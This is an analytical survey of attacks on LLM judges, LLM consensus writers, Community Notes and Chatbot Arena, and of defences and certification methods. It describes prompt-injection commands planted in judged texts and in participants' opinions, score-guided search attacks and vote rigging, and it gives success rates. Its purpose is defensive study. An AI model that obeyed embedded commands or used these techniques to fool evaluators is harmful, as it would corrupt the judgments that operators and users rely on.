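The only test on a commercial service shows how an attacker can use its scores. Li, Xu and colleagues submitted a flawed answer to PAI-Judge, whose models and instructions Alibaba does not disclose. Five of the fixed templates and an ordinary search hardly changed the scores. A search tailored to the platform and guided by its scores produced a stable gain only after they added long stretches of irrelevant text. The answer's average score then moved between about 3 and 8 as the length changed. Because they tested a single answer, the result proves only that such a weakness existed.

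### What a transfer table measures

Maloyan and Namiot (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, report transfer rates between judge models. Attacks transferred from one open model to another succeeded 50.5–62.6% of the time, and those transferred from open models to GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which they call "frontier" models, succeeded 22.4–35.2% of the time. Comparing these rates with the success of the same attacks without transfer changes the impression that the frontier models are much better protected against attacks developed on surrogates.

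| Attack | Used directly on open models | From open to open | Used directly on frontier models | From open to frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain command | 61.4% | 62.6% | 31.1% | 28.7% |
| Rare words, then a command | 50.6% | 50.5% | 27.0% | 22.4% |
| Misleading context, then a command | 61.0% | 61.0% | 39.9% | 32.5% |
| Search guided by the model's feedback | 68.1% | 58.3% | 44.3% | 35.2% |

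The first three attacks follow fixed patterns that were not tuned on any particular model, so using them on a second model is hardly a transfer, and their success rates between open models are almost identical to the direct rates. Only the last attack adapts to a model. When prepared on an open model, it achieved 86% of its direct success rate on other open models and 79% on the frontier models. Most of the difference between open and frontier models therefore comes from the frontier models being harder to attack by any route, and withholding their weights seems to explain little of it.

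The design doesn't support much precision. Maloyan and Namiot used 50 prompts per condition and five models, all of them now old. They tested transfer only with attacks that had worked on the first model, which favours transfer. They studied attackers who write the text being judged and attackers who can alter the judge's instructions, but they don't specify which kind the transfer figures describe. They report margins of error of about 4 percentage points for direct success rates on 200 trials, but a sample of that size would normally give 7.

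Combining judges gave more protection. When seven judges with different architectures voted on each text, the attacks succeeded only 10–19% of the time. A writer would then have to mislead several models at once, which is difficult because an attack that works on one model does not always work on others.

### Arguments travel better than altered wording

A larger experiment shows which kinds of text transfer. *JevAdvBench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied decision models, which read a text and return a probability, one of several options or a level on a scale, instead of a written answer. The target was Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe that outsiders can query but not download. The experiment used 862 questions typical of tasks that businesses automate, such as sorting customer support requests or moderating posts.

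For each question, a language model proposed changes to the input, using Jev's replies to guide its next proposals, until the decision was wrong or the budget ran out. Other language models then checked the 7,802 altered inputs and discarded 2,216 because the right answer had changed. Hu and colleagues sent the rest, without further search, to eight open models built in different ways.

| Change to the input | Correct decisions flipped on Jev | Range on the eight other models |
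|---|---|---|
| Altered characters, words or sentences | 13.4% | 6.1–12.2% |
| Added background, opinions or flawed arguments | 67.5% | 54.4–90.9% |
| Added commands | 76.6% | 44.0–84.2% |
| Reordered material or misleading extra options | 7.4% | 4.6–12.7% |
| All changes | 46.3% | 34.0–51.7% |

Repeating an unchanged request turned a correct decision into a wrong one only 0.17% of the time, so chance explains almost none of the flipped decisions. On two of the eight models, the inputs borrowed from Jev flipped a larger share of correct decisions than they did on Jev.

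Results differed widely among the four groups. Altered characters flipped 24.1% of Jev's decisions, after a median of 578 queries when they succeeded, but 6.7–12.7% of decisions on the other models. Such changes seem to exploit details specific to one model. A flawed argument for the wrong answer flipped 77.2% of decisions on Jev and 55.0–96.0% elsewhere. Successful arguments and commands took a median of 24 queries. Two models that compare the meanings of texts and were not trained to follow instructions resisted commands better than most, which suggests that commands exploit something instruction-following models have in common.

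Querying the target still helped. On a sample of 465 attacks, the first proposal flipped 13.1% of Jev's decisions, and the full search flipped 43.2%. An attacker who can't query her target could run the search on another model instead, and the transfer figures suggest that attacks relying on arguments would work almost as well.

For 586 of the 862 questions behind these results, the reference answer was the one that Jev gave consistently, so a "correct" decision by another model often means one that agrees with Jev. A panel of language models agreed with 98.8% of the labels that came from Jev, but no person checked most of them. Hu and colleagues also ran no gradient attack on the open models, so their transfer rates are only lower bounds on what an attacker with the weights could achieve.

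### Instructions embedded in an opinion

A model that writes a group's consensus statement reads every participant's opinion, so any participant can include a command to the model in theirs. Gudiño-Rosero's doctoral thesis, *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), tests this in a chapter based on joint work with Zambrano, Grandi and Hidalgo.

The opinions came from a 2023 experiment in Britain, in which groups of about five people discussed public policy questions and a language model drafted statements for them. The attack study used 62 questions beginning with "Should". For each group, the researchers replaced one person's opinion with a text instructing the model to support or oppose the policy, whatever the others thought. They wrote 40 such texts in five styles: emotional appeals, false authority, claims that agreement is impossible, direct orders and invented statistics.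 Some included an instruction to ignore the original task, and others included a false statement that the task was finished, followed by a new one.

Seven fairly small models, including Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3.5, GPT-OSS 20B and GPT-4.1 Nano, then wrote statements from the original and the altered opinions. A classifier labelled each statement as agreeing with the policy, disagreeing with it or ambiguous. If an attack changed the label, that counted as a failure of the model. To avoid blaming attacks for ordinary mistakes, the researchers kept only the 35,521 pairs in which the original statement matched the group's majority view.

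The experiments revealed widespread vulnerability. The attacks worked best when groups were almost evenly divided and when the attacks were written in a rational, instruction-like tone. They also pushed statements more easily towards the manifesto positions of conservative, unionist parties than towards those of left-wing, pro-independence parties.

For divided groups, the comparison with the original opinions can't separate the effect of the command from the effect of a changed vote. If three people support a policy and two oppose it, and the attacker's text replaces one supporter's opinion, an ordinary opinion against the policy would also have reversed the majority. A useful control would separate the two effects by replacing the same opinion with a sincere one on the attacker's side.

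These attacks need no weights because they don't depend on the details of any one model. The model receives the operator's instructions and the participants' opinions as one text, and nothing in that text reliably marks which instructions come from the operator. Because developers have trained the model to follow instructions, it may also follow those a participant writes into an opinion. The researchers wrote their 40 texts by hand and used the same collection against all seven models, without gradients, scores or a surrogate. Unlike a strategic voter, the attacker doesn't have to guess the other participants' opinions. Withholding a consensus writer's weights therefore does little to prevent these attacks.

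In practice, the other participants are an obstacle to an attacker. In the British experiment, they chose between several drafts, wrote criticisms and then selected a final statement. The attack study covered only the first drafts, and a group might well reject a statement that ignored most of its members.

Gudiño-Rosero also tested defences on Llama 3.1 8B. A separate reasoning model first screened each opinion for embedded instructions. It flagged 99.31% of the attacking texts and none of the genuine opinions, and the system replaced flagged texts with a note that an opinion had been deleted. The next step reduced each remaining opinion to a position for or against the policy and a short list of reasons. Finally, reinforcement learning trained the writer to follow the majority. Together, these defences substantially reduced the number of statements that moved in the attacker's direction,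 and did better than other recent defences.

The filter scored nearly perfectly against simple attacks that made no attempt to avoid it. Because the filter is a known model, a participant who could run it might reword her text until it passed. Gudiño-Rosero expects attackers to adapt in this way and notes that attacks using strings of characters meant only for machines are a largely unsolved problem. The proposed answer relies partly on secrecy, with either a private model writing the list of reasons or the system picking a model at random from a large pool each time. After a leak, it is easier to make a new random choice than to replace a network's weights.

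Reducing each opinion to a position also makes the system more like a vote. On a yes-or-no question, majority rule gives participants no reason to misstate their positions, but they can still try to influence the statement's wording and its reasons. Hu and colleagues found that a bad argument without a command moved decisions nearly as well as a command, and a filter for commands would probably let such an argument through. The operator of a deliberation can't simply block arguments, because she has asked participants to make them.

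## Community Notes, an aggregator whose code and data are public

Most of the experiments so far used models researchers built or borrowed for the purpose. Community Notes is in daily use on X, and X publishes both the code that scores notes and the ratings it uses. Anyone can run the code on the data and get nearly the same fitted values that X uses, so an attacker has something close to white-box access. Researchers have also worked out what an attack would require, so we can estimate how much work publishing the code and data saves an attacker.

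### How a note gets its score

When a contributor proposes a note, other contributors rate it "Helpful" (1), "Somewhat Helpful" (0.5) or "Not Helpful" (0). Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, describe the core of the scoring code, which predicts the rating that user $u$ gives note $n$ as

$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average rating across the system, $i_u$ is the rater's general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and $i_n$ is the note's own score. The numbers $f_u$ and $f_n$ place the rater and the note on a single scale of viewpoints, which usually corresponds to political orientation. Their product is positive when the rater and the note are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. The code fits all these numbers to the ratings, with a penalty on large values. X shows a note publicly if $i_n$ is above about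 0.40 and the note passes some further checks.

If the raters' numbers stay fixed, scoring a note is fitting a line. Each rating is a point, with the rater's viewpoint on the horizontal axis and the rating, minus $\mu$ and $i_u$, on the vertical axis. The line's slope is $f_n$, and its height at viewpoint zero is $i_n$. The score therefore estimates how a rater in the middle would respond to the note.

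Suppose a note has 70 ratings, which is about the average, and that $\mu$ and every $i_u$ are 0.17. A Helpful rating then leaves 0.66 for the note's score and the viewpoint term to explain. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, give the penalty weights as 0.15 for scores and 0.03 for viewpoints. With those weights, the note's score depends heavily on who rated it:

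| Ratings on the note | Score |
|---|---|
| 70 Helpful, all from raters at 0.4 | 0.338 |
| 140 Helpful, all from raters at 0.4 | 0.352 |
| 35 Helpful from raters at 0.4 and 35 from raters at −0.4 | 0.574 |
| 70 Helpful from raters at 0.4 and 2 from raters at −0.4 | 0.414 |
| 70 Helpful from raters at 0.4 and 1 from a rater at 1 | 0.355 |
| 70 Helpful from raters at 0.4 and 1 Not Helpful from a rater at 1 | 0.400 |

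When all the raters share a viewpoint, their ratings are equally consistent with a good note and with one that merely appeals to their side. The penalty on viewpoints is lighter, so the fit attributes much of the support to viewpoint. Raters with a viewpoint of 0.4 can't push the score above 0.367, however many of them there are. Two Helpful ratings from the other side are enough to pass the threshold, because a note that appealed only to one side shouldn't have received them.

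This protection is weaker near the middle of the scale. Seventy raters at 0.3 would give the note a score of 0.41 with no support from the other side. In *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) point out that the penalty also keeps new raters close to zero until they have rated enough notes, so they look like the neutral raters whose ratings count most. X separately requires at least four Helpful ratings from each side of the scale.

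### Fabricating agreement

If two well-placed ratings can have more effect than 70 others, an attacker may need only a few accounts on the right parts of the scale. Selvam and colleagues studied an attacker who controls several accounts, can see all published notes and ratings, and can rate any note. The attacker doesn't break into anything, although X's rules forbid coordinated manipulation.

The attacker first gives each account a rating history that places it at a chosen viewpoint. This requires predicting how a person with that viewpoint would rate each note, which depends on the note's $i_n$ and $f_n$. Selvam and colleagues trained a small neural network to estimate both from the note's text, using values they obtained by running X's code on X's data. The accounts then all rate the target note as helpful. Because they appear to disagree about most things, the code treats their support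 as agreement across viewpoints.

The researchers tested this on the public data up to January 2025, which contained 126.9 million ratings of 1.85 million notes. X was showing 7.9% of the notes as helpful, had rated 4.0% as not helpful, and was waiting for more ratings on the rest. In a simulation of the first phase, 100 accounts each rated 100 notes and aimed for viewpoints spread evenly from −0.5 to 0.5. The code assigned them viewpoints from about −0.4 to 0.4.

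For the second phase, Selvam and colleagues calculated how many ratings would lift each note over the threshold by repeatedly adding whichever single rating raised the note's score most. They included only notes less than two weeks old, because X locks a note's status after that. The table gives the share of notes that an attacker could lift over the threshold with fewer than ten ratings, depending on the viewpoints available to her accounts.

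| Notes with a score below | Viewpoints from −0.4 to 0.4 | Viewpoints from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 (threshold for "Not Helpful") | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.13 (lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 0.24 (lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| 0.40 (all notes below the threshold) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

An attacker could lift up to 10.7% of notes below the median if its accounts could take any viewpoint that real raters hold. The figure is 7.0% for the viewpoints that the simulated accounts reached. Placing accounts precisely doesn't seem to matter much. Moving each added rating to a random point within 0.15 of its ideal viewpoint meant that the attacker needed at most one more rating in 99% of cases.

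No note below the "Not Helpful" threshold was this easy to lift. The attack works best on notes that already have some support. These may be misleading notes that one side likes or accurate notes that haven't yet persuaded enough people. The data doesn't separate the two, so 7.0% isn't the share of false notes that an attacker could get published.

### How a "Not Helpful" rating can raise a score

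Selvam and colleagues also found that a "Not Helpful" rating sometimes raises a note's score, as the last two rows of the worked example show. A rater at 1, far out on the same side as the note's supporters, raises the score from 0.338 to 0.355 by rating the note Helpful, but to just under 0.400 by rating it Not Helpful.

The 70 supporters form a cluster at 0.4, and a low rating far to their right pulls that end of the fitted line down. The line still has to pass near the cluster, so it pivots and its height at zero goes up. If the note appealed to that side's politics, the most committed person on that side should have liked it. Since she didn't, the fit attributes less of the support to viewpoint and more to the note itself.

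A vote against a note can help it only when the existing raters cluster tightly on one side and the new rater is further out on the same side. Selvam and colleagues describe this effect as arguably undesirable. It also shows how access to the rule helps an attacker, since nobody is likely to guess that the effect exists. But an attacker doesn't need it, because Helpful ratings from accounts on the other side work too.

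### What the simulation leaves out

Four of the seven researchers, Baxter, Hilgard, Miller and Coleman, work on Community Notes at xAI, and Selvam was previously an intern on the team. They know the system well but have an interest in showing that the weakness is manageable and that their remedy works. Outsiders can repeat most of the analysis with the public code and data.

The simulation covers only the core formula. X also looks for accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes in similar ways, and it recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters. A note with many tags such as "Sources not included or unreliable" needs a score of 0.5 instead of 0.4. Some of these checks would probably do little against a single attack on one note, and the accounts from the first phase already meet the requirement for support from both sides. The checks should matter more against an attacker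 who reuses the same accounts, because the pattern gets easier to detect.

The simulation also leaves out other people's reactions. Once X displays a note, more contributors see and rate it, and a poor one may lose its status. But some simplifications make the attack look harder than it is. Adding the best rating at each step may not find the smallest set, and an attacker could also give her accounts a history of harsh ratings, which would make their Helpful ratings count for more.

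### What the published code and data were worth

Selvam and colleagues estimate the cost of lifting one note as

$$C = c_m + n_v n_a c_a + n_v c_v,$$

where $c_m$ is the cost of building the prediction model, $n_v$ is the number of ratings needed, $n_a$ is the number of accounts needed for each usable rating, $c_a$ is the cost of an account and $c_v$ is the cost of casting a rating. An account costs about \$3 a month, the price of a prepaid phone plan, because X requires a verified phone number. A rating costs about \$0.05, or ten seconds at California's minimum wage. For ten ratings from ten accounts, the total is

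$$\$0 + 10 \times \$3 + 10 \times \$0.05 = \$30.50,$$

of which the accounts make up 98%.

This estimate leaves out the first phase. If each of the ten accounts casts 100 ratings to establish its viewpoint, that adds \$50 at the same price per rating. Accounts must also be at least six months old, so an attacker who paid for the phone plans throughout would spend \$180 on them instead of \$30. The first note would then cost about \$230, but she could reuse the accounts for other notes.

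The model costs almost nothing because X supplies everything needed to train it. Converting the text of every note into numbers costs at most \$20, and the values the model learns to predict come from the public code and ratings. If X kept the code and ratings secret, an attacker would lose those values, the current score of the note she wants to promote, and the viewpoints of the people who have rated it.

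She could still read the notes and see which ones X displays, and unless X stopped explaining how the system works, she would know that a note needs support from people who usually disagree. In most cases she could probably tell from the text which side a note favours, since the scale of viewpoints is largely political. She wouldn't need a model to place an account on one party's side of the scale, because an account should end up there if it consistently rates notes the way a committed supporter of that party would. Nobody seems to have tested how precise this placement would be, but the tolerance of 0.15 suggests that it needn't be very precise.

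She would find it harder to tell which notes she could lift. Suppose she doesn't mind which note she lifts and tries ten ratings on one below-median note after another. If 7% of these notes are vulnerable and she places her accounts well, she would need about 14 attempts on average. The 13 failures would cost her only \$6.50 in ratings, but they would expose her accounts to the checks for coordinated rating. If she wants to lift one particular note, she can add accounts on both sides until its status changes. Each status update then works like a slow decision query, though other people's ratings may also have caused the change.

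The nearest measured cost of building a model without inside access comes from work on chatbot leaderboards. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) put the cost of training classifiers to recognise anonymous chatbots at \$440. If a model of Community Notes cost the same, the estimate for one note would rise from \$30.50 to \$470.50. A campaign against 100 notes with the same ten accounts would cost \$4.40 more per note. The tasks differ enough that this is only a guess at the order of magnitude, but it suggests that secrecy would deter someone with a passing interest in one note much more than an organised group.

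### The 48-hour delay

X publishes ratings 48 hours late, so an attacker can't calculate the current score of a new note or see where its raters stand. This is why Selvam and colleagues had to predict the numbers from the text. An attacker can still see the scoring rule, which changes little from one day to the next.

According to figures that Truong and colleagues cite, published notes reach Helpful status after an average of 26 hours, by which time most of the attention to a post has usually passed. Many notes therefore get their status within the first two days, before outsiders can see any of their ratings. The figures of 7.0% and 10.7% are for an attacker who knows all the ratings on a note, so they probably overstate what she could reliably do in that time.

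From the third day until X locks the note's status at two weeks, the attacker can see all but the most recent ratings, so the delay hinders her little, especially on a note that has stopped attracting attention. A longer delay would hide the ratings for more of this period. It would also hinder outside researchers, but far less than withholding the data altogether.

### Asking a random sample of raters

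X kept its code public after the attack. Selvam and colleagues considered making each part of the attack harder and found that most options had drawbacks. Stricter identity checks would exclude legitimate contributors, tests to keep out automated accounts would slow everyone down, and a higher threshold would delay good notes. They instead increased $n_a$, the number of accounts an attacker needs for each usable rating.

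Contributors rate some notes they come across on their own and others that X asks them to rate, through a notification or a feed of notes that need ratings. The new check recalculates each note's score using only the ratings that X asked for. If the result differs too much from the score based on all the ratings, X doesn't show the note as helpful. An attacker can rate any note, but she can't choose which of her accounts X asks for ratings.

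If X asks one contributor in 100 about a note, an attacker with ten accounts would have 0.1 accounts in the sample on average. She would need 1,000 accounts to average ten, which raises the estimated cost from \$30.50 to about \$3,000, or \$8,000 if she pays for the ratings that establish each account's viewpoint. The 1% rate is an illustration, and Selvam and colleagues don't give X's actual rate.

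This defence works even if the attacker has read the code, because she does not know the outcome of a random draw. X makes a new draw for each note, so the secret is easy to replace, as Kerckhoffs's principle recommends. By these rough figures, sampling adds about \$2,970 to the cost of a first note, compared with \$440 for secrecy. The attacker could also reuse 1,000 accounts, but a group that large would be harder to hide.

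The hundredfold increase depends on the assumption that attackers and honest contributors answer requests equally often. If honest contributors answered one request in five and the attacker's accounts answered every one, each of her accounts would count as much as five honest ones. Selvam and colleagues don't report how many notes the check has blocked or whether attackers had targeted any of them.

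### Suppressing good notes

The new check stops X from showing an undeserving note, but it doesn't restore a note that coordinated ratings have pushed below the threshold. Selvam and colleagues found that a handful of ratings would bring many displayed notes below 0.40, although X sometimes lets a note keep its status until its score falls below 0.39.

Truong and colleagues studied suppression across the whole system. They ran X's public code on simulated ratings, because nobody knows the true quality of real notes or the motives of real raters. Their main experiments had 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.84 million ratings, with the numbers of ratings per note and per rater distributed as they are on X. Each note had a true helpfulness and viewpoint, so they could count the algorithm's mistakes.

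The code made many mistakes even when raters were honest. When 2,000 raters each rated all 2,000 notes, it failed to publish only 1.3% of the helpful ones. With a realistic number of ratings, it failed to publish over 40% of them in most conditions, and over 80% when raters differed a lot in how generous they were.

They then added bad raters who rated helpful notes as unhelpful. X's code includes a filter that removes people whose ratings often disagree with the final decisions, and it worked while bad raters were rare. Once about 12% of raters were bad and always rated this way, they shifted the decisions enough that the filter no longer caught them, and the code published only unhelpful notes.

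Groups needed to make up about 20% of raters to suppress every helpful note on one side while leaving the other side's notes alone. The share needed to suppress 90% of the targeted notes fell to as little as 5% when raters were polarised, or when they mostly rated notes from their own side or mostly from the other side. Such an attack would be easier to notice, because the share of the targeted notes that X published fell from about 20% to 1%.

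The bad raters only need to recognise a helpful note and rate it down, which doesn't require the model, so withholding the code would not stop them. In the simulation, though, they know each note's true helpfulness, which real people would sometimes misjudge. Truong and colleagues' copy of the public data lists 1,153,498 raters, and 12% of them would be about 138,000 people. Breaking the whole system would take vastly more accounts than lifting one note, though suppressing notes on a single topic would probably take far fewer than breaking the whole system.

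### Giving some raters more weight

Goyal and colleagues propose to change the formula itself. In the current one, once the code has accounted for viewpoint and generosity, every rater has the same influence on a note's score. They multiply the note's score by a number $\rho_u$ for each rater:

$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + \rho_u i_n + f_u f_n.$$

A rater whose ratings tend to rise and fall with the scores of the notes she rates gets a high $\rho_u$ and more influence. Someone who rates at random, always gives the same rating or follows only her politics gets a low $\rho_u$. New raters start at 1, the weight every rater has now.

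They tested this on 45 million ratings of 365,431 notes from the six months before the 2024 US presidential election. Their formula needed 26–40% fewer ratings to match the accuracy that the current formula reaches with 20 to 160 ratings. This test compared each formula's estimates with its own later ones, so a formula that settled quickly on the wrong answer would also do well. But in simulations where the quality of each note was known, the new formula also made smaller errors, even when half the raters were bad.

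Goyal and colleagues also simulated 100 groups of 10 to 80 accounts, each group trying to suppress highly rated notes from the other side. The average squared change in the targeted notes' scores was 8.2–38.8% smaller than under the current formula. The improvement was modest partly because the attacking accounts belonged to real raters with ordinary histories and so started with ordinary weights.

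The two-phase attack might get around this defence. In its first phase, each account rates notes as an honest person with a certain viewpoint would, which includes rating better notes higher. Such accounts would probably earn normal or high weights, which they could then use on the target. Goyal and colleagues didn't test this attack, but they acknowledge that someone could rate honestly to build a reputation and then exploit it. Because the ratings are public, the attacker could also calculate her accounts' weights before attacking the target.

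### Systems that publish less

Many commercial recommenders, such as those of Netflix and Amazon, keep their code and most of their data private. Researchers have studied attacks on recommenders for more than 20 years, usually with fake profiles whose ratings promote an item or demote a competitor's. Selvam and colleagues list four standard types. Roughly, the fake users rate items at random (random attacks), at each item's average rating (average attacks), or according to what is popular in general (bandwagon attacks) or with a particular audience (segment attacks). Shoppers can see much of that information on the site. These methods exploit the fact that recommenders generally suggest what similar users liked, just as the crude attack on search rankers exploited the fact that they matched the searched words.

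Meta and TikTok have launched their own versions of Community Notes. Truong and colleagues report that both use X's core algorithm but give outsiders no access to their data or code. An attacker on either platform could still use X's code and ratings as a surrogate, and accounts that can pass for opposing partisans on X could presumably do so elsewhere. Secrecy may therefore protect a platform less once another company has published a similar system, though no published experiment seems to have tested whether attacks transfer this way.

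Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard of language models, relies on a different secret, namely which model wrote each answer. A visitor enters a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry method, which reward models also use. To promote a model, an attacker must work out which answer came from it. Huang and colleagues did so with more than 95% accuracy for most models, using simple classifiers that counted the words in answers to prompts the attacker had chosen. They trained each classifier on 50 answers from the target model and 50 from others. This work cost \$440, which was nearly the whole cost of attacking a site with no other defences.

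They then simulated the voting on 1.7 million past votes. Moving a leading model up one place usually took fewer than 1,000 votes. Moving the fifth-ranked model to first took 3,127, while moving the lowest-ranked model they tested up four places took only 381. Because the site pairs models at random, the attacker had to enter 206,000 prompts to cast those 3,127 votes, or about 66 for each vote. Random sampling of raters similarly makes attacks on X more laborious.

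*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way round much of this protection. The site calculates all the scores together, so a vote between two other models can affect the target's rank, for example by lowering a rival just above it. An attacker who identifies every model can therefore use every vote to help the target. In their simulations, hundreds of votes could improve a model's ranking. In one demonstration, this method raised a model by 15 places, whereas about 27,000 ordinary votes raised it by one.

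Min and colleagues designed the attack for two levels of access. An attacker who has the past votes can recalculate the whole ranking for each possible vote and pick the most useful one. An attacker who has only the published scores estimates how her vote would change the scores of the two models she is voting on. Keeping the vote records private therefore makes the attack less exact but doesn't prevent it, because the leaderboard has to publish some kind of ranking.

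Huang and colleagues suggest publishing a slightly wrong ranking. Honest visitors tend to prefer the better models, so the site can identify an attacker whose votes between the models she isn't targeting look random. She can avoid detection by following the published ranking. If the site adds noise to that ranking, her votes reproduce the errors and she can be identified again, but everyone else gets a less accurate leaderboard. Making each action more expensive might be more effective. If the site rejected reused prompts, an attacker would have to train new classifiers for every attempt, at about \$2.20 per attempt. Moving the second-ranked model to first took 45,000 prompts in the simulation, so the cost would rise from \$440 to roughly \$99,000.

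### Manipulation outside simulations

The researchers simulated all the attacks on Community Notes and Chatbot Arena described here rather than running them on the live systems. In 2024, they told Chatbot Arena's operators about the weakness. The operators said at the time of Huang and colleagues' paper that they knew of no attempt to manipulate the leaderboard.

Real contributors to Community Notes behave in partisan ways. Truong and colleagues cite reports of politically motivated down-rating and evidence that many contributors want to correct their ideological opponents. But people who down-rate notes they dislike may be sincere and may not be coordinating with anyone. Goyal and colleagues call partisan bloc voting, random flooding and constant-rating spam the most prevalent real-world attacks, but they cite no documented cases. None of these studies identifies a real group that built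 up accounts on both sides to fabricate agreement.

That doesn't prove nobody has tried. A successful attack of this kind would look like a note that people with different views found helpful, and X's checks may have stopped other attacks without any public record. On X, outsiders can at least search the published ratings for suspicious patterns, which they can't do on Meta or TikTok.

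## What withholding weights costs those who check the system

Outsiders who check an aggregator face the same obstacles as attackers, since both look for its failures. Researchers, for example, used the public code and data of Community Notes to find a flaw that X then guarded against. If an operator withholds the weights, some checks still work, some get weaker and a few become impossible.

### What different checks require

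The simplest checks count how often an aggregator breaks a rule it ought to follow. To test whether a voting network treats voters equally, a checker can submit a profile, swap two voters' rows and submit it again. The winner shouldn't change. If it stays the same in 3,000 random tests, the checker can be 95% confident that fewer than about one swap in 1,000 would change it. This takes 6,000 queries and no access to the weights. But the result holds only for the kind of profile the checker drew, and the network could still treat voters unequally in profiles that rarely come up.

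Checkers who have only past results can run fewer tests. If the operator publishes the ballots, anyone can count how often the network failed to elect a candidate who beat every other candidate head to head. But testing whether a voter could have gained by misreporting requires comparing the results of two profiles, and a past election provides only one of those results.

| Check | What the checker needs |
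|---|---|
| How often a candidate who beats all the others loses | Past ballots and results |
| How often swapping two voters' ballots changes the winner | Trial queries |
| The best misreport in one profile, with few candidates and ranked ballots | Trial queries |
| A search for worst cases among bids or texts | Trial queries, though gradients often help |
| A proof that no bid in a continuous range pays better than honesty | Weights |
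| Who could take part and how the operator worded the questions | Documents and data |

With five candidates, a checker can find a voter's exact regret in one profile by trying all 120 rankings. Checking every profile is much harder, because three voters can produce 1.7 million profiles and ten can produce about $6 \times 10^{20}$. When scores or bids vary continuously, nobody can list all the profiles, so a checker who wants a guarantee has to reason about the network itself.

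### Proving how much a misreport can gain

*Certifying Strategyproof Auction Networks* (Curry, Chiang and colleagues, 2020) replaces the gradient search for a bidder's best misreport in a learned auction with a search guaranteed to find it.

Suppose a network with a single ReLU neuron sells one item to one bidder. If she bids $b$, she wins with probability $\max(0, 2b-1)$ and pays 0.5 times that probability. She values the item at 0.8. An honest bid wins 60% of the time and costs her 0.3, so her utility is 0.18. A solver can find her best bid by checking the neuron's two states. The neuron is off when she bids 0.5 or less, and she then gets nothing. When it is on, her utility is $0.6b - 0.3$, which reaches its maximum of 0.3 at $b = 1$. There are no other cases, so her regret is exactly 0.12. A gradient search that started from a bid of 0.3 would find a slope of zero and stop there.

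For a larger network, Curry and colleagues write every layer as a set of constraints. Suppose a neuron's input $z$ must lie between a negative number $l$ and a positive number $u$. The solver gets a variable $\delta$, which can only be 0 or 1, and the neuron's output $y$ must satisfy

$$y \ge 0,\qquad y \ge z,\qquad y \le u\delta,\qquad y \le z - l(1-\delta).$$

When $\delta$ is 1, the second and fourth constraints force $y$ to equal $z$. When $\delta$ is 0, the first and third force $y$ to be 0, so the four constraints reproduce ReLU exactly. The checker then fixes the bidder's true values and the other bids, and uses the solver to find the permitted bid with the highest utility.

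One of the networks has 128 hidden neurons, which allows up to $2^{128}$ combinations of on and off. The solver avoids trying them all by calculating an upper limit on what a group of combinations could yield, and discarding the group if that limit is no better than a bid it has already found. When no groups remain, the best bid found is optimal. That bid is also the strongest possible attack, so a bidder who had the weights and knew the other bids could run the same program to find it.

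Curry and colleagues first had to change RegretNet. The solver can't represent softmax exactly, so they replaced it with a piecewise-linear function. RegretNet's payment formula also multiplies the networks' outputs by the bids, which slows the solver. In a faster version, they dropped the formula and trained the network not to charge honest bidders more than their expected value. The network still overcharged them on about 5% of profiles, by at most 0.0083. The table gives results for the faster version, where each bidder values each item between 0 and 1.

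| Bidders | Items | Regret found by gradient search | Certified regret | Average solving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.011 | 0.03 seconds |
| 2 | 2 | 0.006 | 0.011 | 5.5 seconds |
| 3 | 2 | – | 0.021 | 5.0 seconds |
| 3 | 3 | – | 0.024 | 72 seconds |
| 2 | 3 | – | 0.034 | 161 seconds |

Across all the networks compared, gradient search found between 53% and 84% of the certified regret. Found and certified regret were measured on different random profiles, but the samples were large enough that chance can't explain most of the gap.

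Each certificate covers one bidder in one profile. Certifying all three bidders in 1,000 profiles of the three-item auction would take about 60 hours at the average speed on an ordinary desktop computer. This would give a reliable estimate of average regret, but a profile outside the sample could still have much higher regret. Adding items slows the solver more than adding bidders does, because the solver searches only one bidder's bids for each certificate.

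### A proof that covers every profile

*Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation* (Guo, Liu and Conitzer, 2026) gives a stronger guarantee for a simpler kind of auction, which sells a single item without randomness and allows bidders' values to be related. In a truthful auction of this kind, the rule for choosing the winner determines the payments, so a checker only needs to show that a winning bidder who raises their bid still wins.

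Each of their programs contains two copies of the network, with the same bids except that one bidder bids more in the second. The solver looks for any set of bids with which she wins in the first copy and loses in the second. Each bidder needs a separate program for each way she could lose, including no sale, so five bidders require 25 programs. If the solver finds no example in any program, the auction is truthful whatever anyone bids. If it finds one, the designers can train the network on that example. If training fails, they can repair the auction by raising the winner's price to a level above which she always wins.

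Guo and colleagues used tiny networks with two hidden layers of 20 neurons each. They also verified a version of RegretNet whose allocation network has two layers of 50. Verification took 21 to 100 minutes, apparently per auction, for ten of these auctions with five bidders. That allocation network has about 3,200 parameters, while Anil and Bao's voting networks have roughly 10 million. Faster computers alone probably won't make it practical to verify networks that large, because solving time can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

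Keeping the network small enough to verify can also reduce revenue. With five bidders, the verified RegretNet auctions earned on average 2.8% less than an upper bound that truthful auctions may be unable to reach. A conventional second-price auction with a minimum price fell short by 2.4%. Guo and colleagues' own method fell short by 0.87%, but it needs to know the exact distribution of bidders' values.

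Once a proof shows that an auction is strategyproof, a lone bidder can't gain by studying its weights, so the operator has little reason to hide them from her. Colluding bidders might still gain. Gibbard's theorem rules out such a proof for almost any voting network that always elects the most probable of three or more candidates. A checker might still prove a limit on how much any voter can gain, but An and Du say the existing tools work only in restricted settings.

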